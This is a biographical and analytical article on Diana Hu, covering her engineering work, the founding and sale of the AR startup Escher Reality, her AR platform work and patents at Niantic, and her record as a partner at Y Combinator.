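# Diana Hu: from Carnegie Mellon and Escher Reality to managing partner at Y Combinator

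## From Carnegie Mellon to Escher Reality, 2016 to 2018

Diana Hu is an engineer who grew up in Chile and is now a managing partner at Y Combinator (YC), a US startup accelerator, which invests in groups of young companies and advises their founders. In 2016, before she began advising startups, she and Ross Finman founded Escher Reality, which wrote software for augmented reality (AR). AR uses a phone or a pair of glasses to draw digital objects into a live view of the real world.

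Hu studied at Carnegie Mellon University and did machine-learning research at Intel Labs. From 2013 she worked in internet television, first at a service called OnCue and then at Verizon, which bought OnCue. Escher Reality began in spring 2016 and went through Y Combinator (YC) in the summer of 2017. Niantic, the company behind the game Pokémon Go, acquired it in February 2018, and Hu then ran Niantic's AR platform team. According to Tan (2026), in *Diana Hu Is YC's Newest Managing Partner*, she returned to YC as a visiting partner in 2021 and joined full-time in 2022. Tan, YC's president, announced her as managing partner on June 11, 2026.

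YC accepts companies in batches named by season and year, so Escher's batch, Summer 2017, is S17. Founders spend the batch building and attending advisory meetings, which YC calls office hours. The batch ends with Demo Day, when they present to investors. According to Y Combinator (2019), YC was by then running two batches a year and investing $150,000 in each of about 200 companies per batch.

SiliconANGLE's *Pokemon Go's Niantic Labs acquires augmented reality startup Escher Reality* (2018) gave an example that covers most of what Escher was trying to do in AR: a Bulbasaur, a small plant-like dinosaur from the Pokémon games, sitting on a real chair. To draw it there convincingly, a phone has to determine its own exact position and orientation, which engineers call localization. For two people to see the creature from two sides at once, one on an iPhone and one on an Android phone, their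 devices need a shared record of where it is and what it is doing. For a stranger to find it on the same chair the next day, the software needs persistence, meaning that the object stays where somebody left it even after every phone has closed the app.

### Carnegie Mellon, Intel and internet television

Hu's parents had moved from China to Chile, and a US family visa came through when she was 16 or 17. She told Y Combinator's podcast in July 2019 that she moved in with an aunt for the last two years of high school, caught up from algebra to calculus in about a year, and was still taking English as a second language in college.

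Y Combinator's *Diana Hu* lists a bachelor's and a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon, both in electrical and computer engineering, with a focus on machine learning and computer vision (getting information out of images). Hu then worked at Intel and later in television, and her own slides show what the television work involved.

In their October 2015 talk *Where Search Meets Machine Learning*, Hu and Delgado (2015) presented a way to put trained models inside a search engine. Hu was by then Data Science Lead at Verizon, so she had stayed on after the purchase of OnCue. A search engine normally orders its results by a built-in ranking formula. Their framework, ML-Scoring, loaded a trained model as a plug-in, which computed a custom score for each result at query time. On its page about the talk, the conference organizer Lucidworks describes the framework as open source.

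A year later, in *Scaling Verizon IPTV Recommendations with Scala and Spark*, Hu and Horton (2016) explained how Verizon recommended programs to millions of subscribers. Part of the problem was that data scientists built models in one set of programming languages and engineers then rewrote them in another, which was slow and led to differences between the two versions. The solution was to have both groups work in Scala, a programming language, on Spark, a system for spreading a computation over many machines.

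A recommender needs a short list of the most similar items for each item, which takes about a trillion comparisons for a million items. Storing all the results and shuffling them between machines exhausted the memory. Hu and Horton instead kept only a short ranked queue of the best matches so far for each item. Two such queues merge into one of the same kind. Because the grouping of the merges doesn't affect the result and merging with an empty queue changes nothing, the queues form what algebraists call a monoid. The order of the merges doesn't matter either. Each machine can therefore process its own share alone, and the machines need to combine only the short queues. The running time still grew with the square of the number of items, but the memory grew only as *n* log *n*, and the million-item job ran.

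None of this work was in AR, but Hu later counted the television work as part of her preparation. In her view, AR is hardly a single discipline, since it needs distributed systems and hardware as much as vision and graphics. She probably kept her Verizon job through Escher's first months, because the abstract for the talk on September 16, 2016, some months after Escher's founding, refers to the service "we are building at Verizon". No leaving date is public.

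### From an MIT program to the Summer 2017 batch

Hu and Finman had met as Carnegie Mellon undergraduates studying artificial intelligence and computer vision. MIT News' *MIT Sandbox's first acquired startup gives back* describes what they did next. While Hu was in industry, Finman went to MIT and wrote vision algorithms for robots in its Marine Robotics Group. In early 2016 they decided to combine their knowledge and work on AR. Most investment was then going into virtual reality, which replaces the view of the real world, and Finman described their choice of AR as contrarian.

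They founded Escher that spring with only a vague idea of what it would do, according to MIT. It joined the first summer cohort of MIT Sandbox, a new program offering student ventures mentors and up to $25,000. In July, Pokémon Go came out and became a worldwide hit. While playing it, Hu and Finman noticed that players could not share a scene, that an iPhone and an Android phone could not join the same one, and that whatever a player placed in the world was gone when the session ended. Escher built its product to fill those gaps.

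That fall Escher entered I-Corps, a National Science Foundation program that sends technical founders to talk to possible customers. The team interviewed 100 AR and game developers in about seven weeks. Finman credited the interviews with teaching them the market, which mattered because Escher planned to sell to other developers rather than sell games. Y Combinator's *Escher Reality* describes the company as "The backend for Augmented Reality."

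Escher joined YC in June 2017, the same month Apple announced ARKit, its kit for building AR apps on the iPhone. The public got ARKit with iOS 11 in September, though MIT News dates the release to August. On September 21, Unity (2017), whose game engine many AR developers use, described ARKit as newly available to hundreds of millions of iPhone and iPad owners. Google released a developer preview of ARCore, its Android counterpart, on August 29, and Unity (2017) announced it that day. The timing was lucky for Escher because thousands of programmers were about to try AR on phones and run into the limits it had been working on for over a year.

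The company launched publicly in the second week of August. Mañalac (2017) listed it among that week's launches in YC's August 14 newsletter, a week before Demo Day.

### Three problems and a game of Pong

MIT News describes what Escher's algorithms did but not how they worked. The general method is well known, though, and Apple and Niantic later documented their own versions.

The first job was a common layer across devices, what MIT News calls a "unifying layer". A phone running AR tracks its own movement by picking out distinctive points in the camera image, such as the corner of a table, and watching how they shift as the phone moves. It records everything in coordinates that start from wherever the phone was when the app opened. Two phones in one room therefore hold two different sets of coordinates for the same chair, and phones from different makers may also report their tracking data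 in different forms. The common layer has to put those reports into one form and then find the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that turn one phone's coordinates into the other's:

*p*₂ = *R p*₁ + *t*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the positions that the first and second phones record for the same point. If both cameras can identify the same physical points, three that do not lie on a line are enough in principle to determine *R* and *t*, but software uses many more to average out errors. Even a one-degree error in *R* is visible, because it makes an object five meters away appear about nine centimeters out of place.

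The next problem is synchronization, because matching coordinates are enough only for objects that stand still. When an object moves, each phone has to receive its new position quickly, and any delay (latency) makes the displayed position wrong. If the message takes a tenth of a second, a ball travelling at one meter a second is ten centimeters from where the other player sees it. After buying Escher, Niantic named latency as one of the biggest obstacles to shared AR.

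Finman called the remaining problem, saving a scene, "freakishly hard". When an app restarts, the phone begins a new set of coordinates, and the old ones for the chair no longer apply. The software therefore has to store a map of the room's distinctive points, along with the object's place among them. On the next visit, it compares the camera image with the map to work out where the phone is, then draws the object in its old spot. Apple's later version stores a sparse set of 3D landmarks and a list of named anchors, the fixed points to which an app attaches its objects (Lin and Paschich, *Building Collaborative AR Experiences*, 2019). Matching the image to the map is difficult because the room may look different if somebody has moved the chair or drawn the curtains, or if the player comes in through another door.

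Escher demonstrated the technology with an AR version of Pong, the early video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. According to Hu, the ball was a ball of fire that bounced off the real floor and walls and scorched the ground where it hit. The game is a good test because nearly everything in it has to match on both phones. The court must lie on the same patch of floor, the ball must be in the same place at any moment, and both phones must register the same hits and misses. The scorch marks, which the original Pong lacks, record where the ball has hit and must stay in place for both players to see.

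The code for Escher's demo is not public, but Niantic later published its own AR Pong as a lesson for developers, and it shows one way to keep a game consistent across two phones. In Niantic's *Tutorial*, the game cannot start until the second phone has synced with the first, called the host. The host's player taps a flat surface to place the court, and the host sends the location to the other phone. From then on, only the host moves the ball and keeps score. When the other player hits the ball, that player's phone sends the direction of the hit to the host, which performs the bounce and sends back the result. This gives the ball a single official position, but the second player's hits take effect only after a message reaches the host, and that player sees the bounce only after another message comes back. The ball also speeds up by 10% with every hit, so delays that nobody notices at the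 start of a rally become harder to hide later.

The phones exchange only four kinds of message: hits, goals, the ball's position and the court's location. Niantic's code sends goals and the court's location over a channel that guarantees delivery. It sends the ball's position every frame over a channel without that guarantee, which is sensible because a lost position would be out of date a fraction of a second later.

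### Raising money and selling to Niantic

Escher relied heavily on its Pong demo to raise money. Hu recalled in 2019 that investors got in touch after the company showed the demo ahead of Demo Day. She described it as one of the first working examples of multiplayer AR across different kinds of phone. She contrasted this with friends' startups, which used straightforward technology and could offer a paying customer as early proof. She thought founders with an unproven technology first have to show that it can work.

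Some investors still said no. An infrastructure company sells to developers, and Hu said investors would ask whether those developers made money. Jeff Clavier of Uncork Capital led the seed round, and Founders Fund joined. GamesBeat's *Pokémon Go studio Niantic acquires AR firm Escher Reality* put the total raised at $3 million and listed YC and iRobot Ventures among the other backers.

Niantic bought Escher before it could show whether developers would pay. Niantic's *Planet Scale AR* (2018) announced the purchase on February 1, 2018, a little under six months after the public launch. The team had six people. Finman, the chief executive, and Hu, the chief technology officer, both joined Niantic, according to MCV's *Niantic acquires AR outfit Escher Reality*, which adds that the companies did not disclose the terms. There is therefore no public way to judge the investors' return on their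 $3 million. When Craig Cannon, who hosted YC's podcast, told Hu that it must have been one of YC's fastest acquisitions, she said she was not sure it was a good record to set.

Next Reality's *Niantic Acquires Escher Reality to Add Multiplayer Capabilities to Its Apps* called the deal an "acqui-hire", meaning the purchase of a company mainly to get its staff. Escher's developer kit was still in beta testing, with some AR studios using it and, by the founders' count, thousands of developers on a waiting list. Niantic also wanted the software. Its chief executive, John Hanke, said the software would speed up Niantic's own work on shared and persistent AR and that he intended to offer it to outside developers later that year. When Niantic presented its AR platform some months afterwards, Next Reality reported that the platform was based on Escher's computer vision technology.

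### The case for infrastructure first

Hu set out her reasons for building tools before applications in the July 2019 podcast, by which time she ran Niantic's AR platform. She borrowed the frame from Carlota Perez, an economist who studies how new technologies spread. In Perez's installation phase, as Hu explained it, people build the foundations: networks, operating systems, programming languages. The deployment phase follows, when applications multiply because the foundations have made them easy to write. Nobody today would program a website in assembly language, the raw instructions of the processor, and Hu hoped that making an AR app would one day be as simple as putting up a website. Phones had gone through the same sequence, first the devices with iOS and Android and then the flood of apps. AR, she said, was still in installation, so a founder starting in 2019 had better odds with core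 technology than with an app. (Perez's own theory is about whole industrial revolutions that take around half a century each. Hu used it for a single kind of product, which makes it more of an analogy than a forecast.)

She also argued that the timing was right for AR, and she considered timing the part of a startup's luck that founders control least. AR could reuse the cheap cameras, sensors and processors that the phone industry had already paid to develop. Computing was becoming more energy-efficient as well as faster. Under Koomey's law, as she described it, the energy needed for a fixed amount of computation halves about every 18 months. Her example was the iPhone 7, which she said outperformed every MacBook Air on benchmarks while using a fraction of the power, and she expected the trend to bring AR headsets down to a few watts. Wireless speeds were also growing exponentially, following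 wired speeds in a pattern known as Edholm's law, and 5G was about to raise mobile speeds from tens of megabits a second to a gigabit.

These trends are real, but they support a bet on AR in general better than they support Escher's product. Power consumption is the obstacle for glasses, but Escher sold software for phones, and by the autumn of 2017 hundreds of millions of phones could already run AR. Shared games were held back by latency rather than bandwidth, and a connection can carry far more data without delivering each message any sooner. The ball's position in Niantic's Pong is only three numbers, which at 60 frames a second comes to less than a kilobyte a second before network overhead.

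Hu was plainly right that good AR applications were scarce. She called Pokémon Go perhaps the only AR game making significant money. It took in about $890 million in 2017, or 84% of all mobile AR revenue, according to estimates from the research firm SuperData that SiliconANGLE reported. That left around $170 million for all other mobile AR products combined. This was also the best argument against selling tools to AR developers, because it meant that nearly all of Escher's potential customers had little money. Hu knew about this problem, since her investors had asked about it, and she responded by finding investors who were prepared to wait.

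If Escher had waited to sell, it would probably have had to compete with multiplayer tools from the phone platforms themselves. At the time of the sale, Next Reality was reporting that Apple had put off multiplayer support in ARKit until 2019, but both platforms moved toward multiplayer AR within months. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Cloud Anchors, shared reference points stored online that work with both ARKit and ARCore. 9to5Google (2018) described a game in which players on an iPhone and an Android phone fired virtual missiles at each other's targets. Google also offered *Just a Line*, a drawing app that it called the first to let two people create together in AR across the two systems. Escher had shown its cross-platform Pong the year before, but only as a demo that the public couldn't download.

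Apple followed by unveiling ARKit 2 on June 4, according to PocketGamer.biz. It brought shared sessions and persistent content to the iPhone with iOS 12 that fall, as Next Reality's *ARKit 2.0 Brings Persistent, Shared Experiences & 3D Object Detection* reported. Apple's *Creating a multiuser AR experience* describes how one device sends its map of the room to another so that both show the same red panda on the same table. Apple's version linked only Apple devices, so a company could still have sold cross-platform sharing, but Google was offering that too.

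Hu's reading of the technology holds up well, since Apple and Google spent 2018 building the layer that she and Finman had picked out in 2016. A startup might still not have survived on that layer, because Apple and Google could put the same functions into their own kits. Hu said in 2019 that Escher on its own would have done the work at a smaller scale or more slowly. It would also have been competing with Apple and Google for customers who had little money to spend, whereas at Niantic the software belonged to the only company with a large income from mobile AR.

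## Augmented-reality engineering at Niantic

After the sale, Escher's team joined a larger project, the Niantic Real World Platform, which was the common software beneath the company's games. Niantic first described it publicly on June 28, 2018. John Hanke, the chief executive, compared it to an operating system connecting the digital and physical worlds. According to Niantic (2018), the platform would model real places, recognize the objects in them and let several people share one AR scene. Niantic planned to use it for games first and to let a handful of outside developers try it later that year.

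Hu led the platform's AR engineering. On the podcast that Y Combinator released in August 2019, she mentioned a colleague named Ed who ran the other parts of the platform. In 2018, ACM SIGGRAPH, the computer-graphics association, listed her as "lead, augmented reality engineering". By November 6, 2019, she was "Director of AR Platforms", the title she used to sign a post on the company's blog (Niantic, 2019).

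It is less clear when she left Niantic. An online career listing dates her job there from 2018 to 2020, which fits her return to YC in 2021, but the listing is secondhand and doesn't give a month.

### Mapping and occlusion

In her November 2019 post, Hu divided the platform's work into mapping, sharing and understanding reality. Players did most of the mapping. Experienced players proposed interesting places in their neighborhoods, with photos, titles and descriptions, and Hu wrote that Niantic had added more than 9.4 million of them over eight years. Players were proposing over a million more each week. GamesBeat's *Pokémon Go will get new augmented reality features like shared AR* reported that players had submitted 27 million places and that other players had reviewed 26 million, so roughly 36% of the reviewed places were live.

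This map showed places worth visiting but did not record their shape. A title, a photo and a pair of coordinates are enough to send a player to a statue, but a phone also needs the statue's shape to put a Pikachu behind it.

Putting the Pikachu behind the statue requires occlusion, which means hiding all or part of a digital object when a real one stands in front of it. For each pixel, the software has to compare the distance to the digital creature with the distance to the real surface, and draw the creature only where it is nearer. The software can calculate the first distance because it placed the creature. The second is hard to get from an ordinary phone camera, which records color and brightness but not depth.

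Niantic's 2018 video showed Pikachu dodging feet and hiding behind planters. The technology came from Matrix Mill, a computer-vision company. Niantic announced its purchase of the company the same day, and the Matrix Mill team became Niantic's first London office. Hu's role was to bring such improvements into the platform. In November 2019, nearly a year and a half after the video, she told reporters that occlusion, which lets real objects hide virtual characters, was still not in the games.

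### Neon and Tonehenge

Shared AR was much closer to what Escher had been building. Hu said in 2019 that many of the demos behind Niantic's 2018 publicity were largely her team's work. In June 2018, the company showed the press two shared AR games, Codename: Neon and Codename: Tonehenge.

The reviewer in UploadVR's *Hands-On* played Neon in a warehouse room with about half a dozen people. Players ran around collecting white dots from the floor as ammunition, then tapped on one another to fire homing missiles. A target could not dodge a missile but could block it with another. The reviewer scored over 40 hits in the round, which lasted about 90 seconds, and found it "underwhelming". Homing missiles also meant that the phones' estimates of players' positions did not have to match exactly.

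The reviewer preferred Tonehenge, which was not playable. Its players solved a puzzle together by moving virtual objects, which VRROOM's *Niantic Reveals 2 Multiplayer AR Game Concepts* describes as heavy stone structures. Each player saw the others wearing animated masks.

Hu and Niniane Wang, a senior director at Niantic, also presented shared AR at SIGGRAPH 2018. In *Multiplayer Augmented Reality*, they invited visitors to watch people shoot lasers at each other, with every phone showing the same beams. They argued that AR would need shared experiences to become mainstream. The demonstration sounds like Neon, though their description doesn't name it. The public first played Neon in Tokyo that October, according to Niantic's *A Real World Future* (2018). Neon was one of five projects exhibited there, and more than 12,000 people saw the exhibits in total.

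### Relaying a message through a cell tower

In iMore's *Celebrating Women in Tech*, Hu explained that ordinary cloud networking was too slow for such games. It had hundreds of milliseconds of latency, and her team needed tens. If two people are solving a puzzle side by side and one moves a piece, the other should see it move immediately. The team therefore brought peer-to-peer networking, which was used at LAN parties in the 1990s, to phones.

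Niantic's *Low latency datagram-responsive computer network protocol* (2023) describes one version of the idea. The patent application goes back to a filing of June 27, 2018, the day before Hanke presented the platform, and lists Hu, Peter Turner and Jaime Cervantes as inventors. In the usual arrangement, a distant server keeps the master state, the official record of the game, and each phone periodically updates its own copy. One player's action therefore has to travel to the server and then to the other phones before anyone else sees it.

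The inventors' method is to let a nearby piece of the network, such as a cell tower, pass on urgent messages itself. When a player throws a ball, the phone writes a short message describing the throw and sets a flag in its header that marks it as peer-to-peer. The tower reads the flag and checks whether the other player's phone is connected to the same tower. If so, it sends the message straight there, and that phone updates its local copy of the game. If the flag is absent, or the other phone is elsewhere, the tower sends the message to the server. It can also send the server a copy of a peer-to-peer message afterwards, so that the master state catches up. ("Peer-to-peer" here means only that the message skips the server, since it still passes through the tower.)

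The inventors put the usual delay at about 100 milliseconds or more and the tower's at about 10, and their claims mention a range of 1 to 20. Take an invented example, a ball moving at 2 meters a second. Its displayed position would be off by these distances:

by way of the server: 2 m/s × 0.100 s = 0.20 m, or 20 cm

by way of the tower: 2 m/s × 0.020 s = 0.04 m, or 4 cm

A player reaching for a ball that is 20 centimeters from where it appears will probably miss it. A game can hide some of the error by predicting the path of a ball in free flight, but it can't predict when somebody will catch the ball.

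With this shortcut, the tower and the server hold separate records that may disagree. If two players near the edge of two towers' coverage grab the same item, each tower may approve its own player's claim. The server detects the conflict later, perhaps when it sends its next update (the inventors suggest every 1 to 10 seconds), and one player then loses an item that had seemed collected. The method is also no faster for players on different towers.

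Niantic also needs a phone company's cooperation for a version that uses cell towers, because it owns none, and it found a partner in Deutsche Telekom. Habel (2019), in *Deutsche Telekom, Niantic Inc., MobiledgeX and Samsung Showcase World's First Mobile Edge*, announced that visitors to a trade show in Barcelona that February could play Neon on an edge network, in which computers close to the users do work that would otherwise go to a distant data center. MobiledgeX, the Deutsche Telekom company that supplied the software, counted over 2,000 visitors to the demo. Habel promised "ultra-low latency" but gave no measurement, so the event is evidence that Neon ran on an edge network, but not of how much time this saved. For a 2021 demo with the phone company Orange, Niantic reported a latency under 25 milliseconds on 5G.

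### Twenty patents

Patent Leaderboard's *Si ying Diana Hu* lists 20 US patents that name Hu as an inventor. Six belong to Verizon and come from her television work. The other 14 belong to Niantic and share seven titles, because a company can obtain several patents from one original filing. Three of them are for the latency protocol. The total may be one short, since a January 2021 patent cites a parent, number 10,779,136, that is missing from the list.

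All 14 Niantic patents have co-inventors. None has occlusion in its title, which agrees with the credit to the London team.

Another of the Niantic patents is about joining maps from many phones. As with Escher's games, each phone records a room in its own coordinates. In Niantic's *Merging local maps from mapping devices*, a server looks for a feature that appears in two phones' maps, or for evidence that the phones were together, and works out how to convert one set of coordinates into the other. It then stores the maps as points in a graph and the conversions as links between them. This makes it possible to relate two maps that do not overlap, as long as a chain of links connects them. If the first link has rotation *R*₁ and shift *t*₁, and the second has *R*₂ and *t*₂, a position *p*₁ in the first map becomes

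*p*₃ = *R*₂(*R*₁*p*₁ + *t*₁) + *t*₂

in the third. Small errors in each link build up along the chain, so a long one needs accurate links or extra ones to check against.

*Multi-sync ensemble model for device localization* (Hu, Ashok and Turner, 2021) addresses the related problem of finding a phone's position when no single method works everywhere. The software uses clues such as chairs or trees to determine whether the phone is indoors or outdoors, then selects a suitable positioning method. It can also run several methods and average the results.

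The patents suggest which problems Hu's group was working on in 2018 and 2019. They don't show that a product used the methods, because an applicant has to describe an invention that is new and could work, but doesn't have to build or sell it.

### Shared AR reaches Pokémon Go

The group's work reached players through Buddy Adventure, which Hu's post called the first multiplayer AR feature in Pokémon Go. Most of Buddy Adventure was about a player's relationship with one chosen Pokémon, and iMore's *Pokémon Go Buddy Adventure is rolling out now* (2019) reported that it began appearing on December 18, 2019. Pokémon GO Hub listed 15 countries where selected players had a beta version of the multiplayer part, and Serebii's *Saturday* (2019) reported that this part was live worldwide by December 21 for everyone at level 2 or above.

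Niantic's *Dev Insights* (2019) describes a feature that let up to three players place their Pokémon in the same real spot, see all three on their own phones and take a photo. Some early testers had found the prototype frustrating to navigate, but they consistently said "Wow!" when the three creatures appeared together. The article quotes engineers including Turner and Anvith Ekkati, both co-inventors on Hu's patents, but does not mention Hu.

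The feature was cross-platform, like Escher's Pong, but it could tolerate more network delay because the three creatures were only posing for a photo. In Pong, a late message could change who won the point. The harder problem was probably keeping the creatures' positions consistent across phones. When Niantic showed the 2021 demo, Codename: Urban Legends, The Verge Today's *Codename* still highlighted several players interacting with the same AR creatures as a difference from the company's released games.

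Announcing Hu's promotion in 2026, Tan wrote that she had "shipped AR to the 100M+ people playing Pokémon GO." Shared AR launched within her listed dates at Niantic, and she ran the AR platform team, so the claim that she shipped AR in the game is fair. The number is a count of the game's players, though, and Tan gave neither a source nor a period for it. Shared AR required an iPhone 6s or newer, or an Android phone that supported ARCore (ForumBot, 2019, in *Pokémon GO*). Sharing a scene also took good light and at least one friend in the same place. Niantic published no usage figure with the launch, and far fewer than 100 million people may have used the feature. Hu also did not introduce AR to the game, which had offered it since 2016, before Escher had a product.

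### Lightship and Niantic Spatial

Outside developers waited longer for the platform than Hanke had suggested in 2018. Their first substantial chance to use it was the 2019 Beyond Reality contest, which Hu said grew out of a conversation with Ed the year before. Niantic chose ten developers to build on the platform, and JC Soft, a family team, won with *Run to My Heart*. Niantic also set up a fund for outside AR projects. According to Contrary Research, it renamed the platform Lightship in May 2021 and officially released it to developers that November, more than three years after first presenting it. Hu had left by then.

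In 2025 Niantic separated the platform from the games that had paid for it. It announced the sale of its games business to Scopely for $3.85 billion, as ABI Research's *Pursuing AI and XR Efforts with Focus* reported, and moved its mapping and AR work, including the developer tools, into a new company, Niantic Spatial. That June, Asim Ahmed of Niantic Spatial told Bye, in *Niantic Spatial is Building an AI-Powered Map with Snap for AR Glasses*, that players' scans had made about a million places available for precise localization. He said the goal included persistence, one of the missing features that Escher had set out to provide in 2016.

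The maps have since been used outside AR. Trend Hunter's *Niantic Spatial And Coco Robotics Announced A Mapping Partnership* (March 2026) reported that Coco's delivery robots would navigate city streets with the help of images that players had taken at Pokémon Go landmarks.

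## Partner at Y Combinator since 2021

Four years after Escher's batch, Hu returned to YC to advise other founders. Seibel (2021), in *Welcome S21 Visiting Group Partners*, announced her on May 24, 2021 as one of five visiting group partners for the Summer 2021 batch. Visiting group partners are founders and executives who join YC for a batch at a time and do part of a group partner's work. They read applications, interview applicants, hold individual and group office hours, and prepare companies for Demo Day.

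Asked what she was looking forward to, Hu said she related to founders with hard technical problems because her own team had to invent a lot of AR technology. Having grown up in Chile, she also liked that the batch would meet online, because founders abroad could take part without moving away from their customers.

### From visiting partner to managing partner

Hu became a full-time group partner in 2022. Group partners do all of the job that visiting partners share, so they help choose companies as well as advise them. According to Y Combinator's *YC General Partners*, every partner has founded a YC-funded company. In Stanford Online's *The AI Native Company* (2026), a guest lecture that Tan and Hu gave in April 2026, Tan said that partners mainly use office hours to ask what the problem is, who the customer is and how the founders know, before turning to what the company should build.

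Hu's title later changed to "general partner", but there is no public date for the change. The earliest dated use of the title seems to be in Y Combinator's *Ankit Gupta Joins YC as General Partner, Bringing Deep ML Expertise* (September 12, 2025). At Stanford, Hu called herself "one of the general partners". When Tan later listed her positions, he went straight from group partner to managing partner, so YC probably renamed the job rather than promoting her to a new one. The work also sounds much the same. In *Christopher Golda and Grey Baker Join YC as General Partners*, Tan wrote that Golda and Baker would work directly with founders at every stage of their companies. Visiting partners can still be promoted. In *Harshita Arora Joins YC as General Partner* (2026), Tan announced the promotion of Arora, who had been a visiting partner since Summer 2025.

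Y Combinator promoted Hu to managing partner on June 11, 2026. Tan praised her record as an adviser but did not describe the new job. At most investment firms, a managing partner helps run the firm, so Hu may have less time for individual companies.

### YC's count of the work

Tan gave four figures for Hu's work at YC. An older profile by Y Combinator has earlier values for three of them.

| | Older profile | June 2026 |
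|---|---|---|
| Office hours | over 1,700 | over 2,100 |
| Batches | 5 | 18 |
| Companies | not given | nearly 230 |
| Combined value of the companies | $1.7 billion | $7 billion |

The batch counts are hard to reconcile. The older profile works out to about 340 office hours per batch. If both rows are right, Hu held only about 400 more over the next 13 batches, or 31 per batch. YC has also run fewer than 18 batches since she started. There are about 15 from Summer 2021 through Summer 2026, since YC ran two a year in 2021 and moved to four a year in 2025. The newer figure may include earlier batches whose companies came to Hu for advice later, or YC may have updated only some lines of the old profile. The other totals are easier to believe, since they come to about nine meetings per company.

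The $7 billion is also YC's own figure, and Tan did not explain how it was calculated. It is presumably the sum of the companies' valuations at their latest funding rounds. If so, three of the almost 230 companies account for nearly a quarter of it. Before the promotion, the press had reported valuations of about $500 million each for Salient and HappyRobot and $600 million for Reducto.

The value of a portfolio also doesn't measure what one adviser added to it. The founders did most of the work, other investors helped, and YC had picked these companies because it expected them to do well. Hu's judgment in picking them may have mattered as much as her advice, but YC doesn't publish which partner argued for which company. A comparison with similar companies that other partners advised would help, but none is public.

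### Learning a job in order to automate it

At Stanford, Hu told students who wanted to start a company to choose a painful workflow and study the customer's business closely. She said founders should "go undercover" by shadowing the people who do the work or taking the job themselves. Once they know every step, including the ones people handle by phone, email and spreadsheet, they can build an AI agent (a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) to do the repetitive parts. Her examples were Salient, HappyRobot and Reducto, three companies that she had advised and YC had invested in.

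HappyRobot fits the advice best. It sells agents that handle freight companies' phone calls, emails and appointments, and negotiate prices with truck drivers. Its chief executive, Pablo Palafox, had a doctorate in computer vision and had worked at Meta, so he came from outside logistics, as Hu said. He told Lazarus (2026), in *HappyRobot is worth $1.2 billion. Its founder says it’s just ‘getting started’*, that his research background had mattered less than he expected, and that sitting next to customers' operators and seeing how they worked had made the difference. The details matter because mistakes are expensive. Anish Acharya, an investor on HappyRobot's board, pointed out that a model that occasionally generates a made-up price of a million dollars "could be a big problem".

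Salient's agents call borrowers about overdue car loans and process their payments. Its founders worked inside a customer's business, but only after they had something to sell. In 2023 nearly every lender turned them down, until they built a demo in which a clone of Steve Jobs's voice phoned lenders to negotiate a car loan. Lazarus (2025) reported in *How Salient, an AI loan processing startup valued at $500 million* that the first five or six customers signed up after hearing it. When Westlake Financial, a large lender to people with poor credit, agreed to a trial, the founders set up desks in its offices to make sure the agents did not make things up or break debt-collection law. Salient's *About Us* adds that the team moved to Los Angeles to do this.

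Hu also said that the founders of HappyRobot and another company had no background in logistics or finance. The transcript names the other company as Scale AI, probably a mishearing of Salient. If she meant Salient, she overstated the point, because its chief executive, Ari Malik, had worked at Goldman Sachs.

Reducto sells software that turns complicated documents, such as PDFs and spreadsheets, into data that a language model can use. The software makes several passes over each document to catch its own errors. The founders found the problem through their own work rather than by shadowing anyone. They wrote in their launch post that they had struggled with documents while consulting for teams that were adding language models to their products. Hu's argument for the company was that every agent has to read documents, so a better document reader improves all of them. This resembles her 2019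 case for infrastructure, but Reducto's customers, unlike Escher's, have money, and they include a top-five hedge fund and one of the ten largest US companies.

Hu introduced the three as companies that had gone from zero to eight figures in revenue (at least $10 million) within a year. The public record shows fast growth but does not fully support that claim. Salient's annualized recurring revenue, which projects current subscription income over a full year, passed $25 million in December 2025, up from $14 million six months earlier. But Salient says in a job listing, *Technical Recruiter*, that it took "under 2 years" to reach eight figures. Hu may have been counting from the company's first paying customer rather than its founding.

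Hu said that HappyRobot's revenue had grown tenfold in a year. The company had made much the same claim when it raised $44 million in September 2025, according to Soni (2025), in *HappyRobot raises $44 million to expand AI agents for freight operators*. It measured the growth from its previous round, less than a year before. By August 2026, revenue had grown more than fivefold again, Palafox told Lazarus, and investors valued the company at $1.2 billion. Together, the two claims imply 50-fold growth in about 20 months. HappyRobot has not published the starting figure, so revenue could have gone from $100,000 to $5 million or from $1 million to $50 million.

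Reducto has not published revenue either. When it announced a $75 million round in October 2025, Reducto (2025) said it had processed over a billion pages and its monthly processing volume had risen sixfold in six months. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, put its valuation at $600 million, triple its valuation six months earlier. Investors evidently expected a lot of revenue, but the valuation doesn't show how much Reducto already had.

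The examples have a bigger weakness as evidence for the method: Hu chose them because they had succeeded. Other founders may have shadowed truckers or clerks just as carefully and failed, and a lecture about successful founders would leave them out. The method still makes sense because much of what an experienced clerk knows is not written down, so neither a founder nor a language model can learn it by reading.

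Hu also used a chart from Anthropic to argue that there was plenty of room for new AI companies. As she read it, AI tools had reached about 50% penetration in computing and far less in areas such as finance, back-office work and customer service. She expected hundreds of billion-dollar companies to emerge in those areas. But low use can also mean that an industry is hard to sell to, as Salient's founders learned when the lenders turned them down.

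### Robots made in America

YC regularly publishes *Requests for Startups*, lists of ideas it would like founders to work on, though applicants are free to ignore them. Hu wrote two of the 11 entries for Winter 2027.

In "Robots Made in America", she argues that the bottleneck in robotics is moving from software to hardware. Robot foundation models, large models trained to control robots across many tasks, are starting to transfer skills from one robot to another. If one model can run many machines, the supply of machines becomes the bottleneck. The US installed 38,400 industrial robots in 2025, up 12%, but imported most of its robots from Japan and Europe. Even robots assembled in the US can depend on magnets from China. Robots need sintered rare-earth magnets, made by pressing and heating metal powder, for compact, powerful motors, and China made 94% of the world's supply in 2024. After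 China restricted exports in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut production.

Hu's magnet figure is right; the International Energy Agency also gives 94%, up from about 50% in 2005. Her installation figure is close to the preliminary count of 38,000 in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). All of her numbers are about supply, though. Her claim that the bottleneck is moving depends on how well the models transfer skills, and she gives no numbers for that.

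Her other argument is based on a new rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorize most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the US. On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) stopped authorizing new models of foreign-produced mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots, unless the Department of War grants an exemption. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), to count as domestic, a robot must be made in the US, with US parts making up more than 65% of its component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Hu concludes that assembling imported parts will not be enough, and she asks for startups that make magnets, motors, gears, sensors, grippers, chips and batteries, and the machines that produce them.

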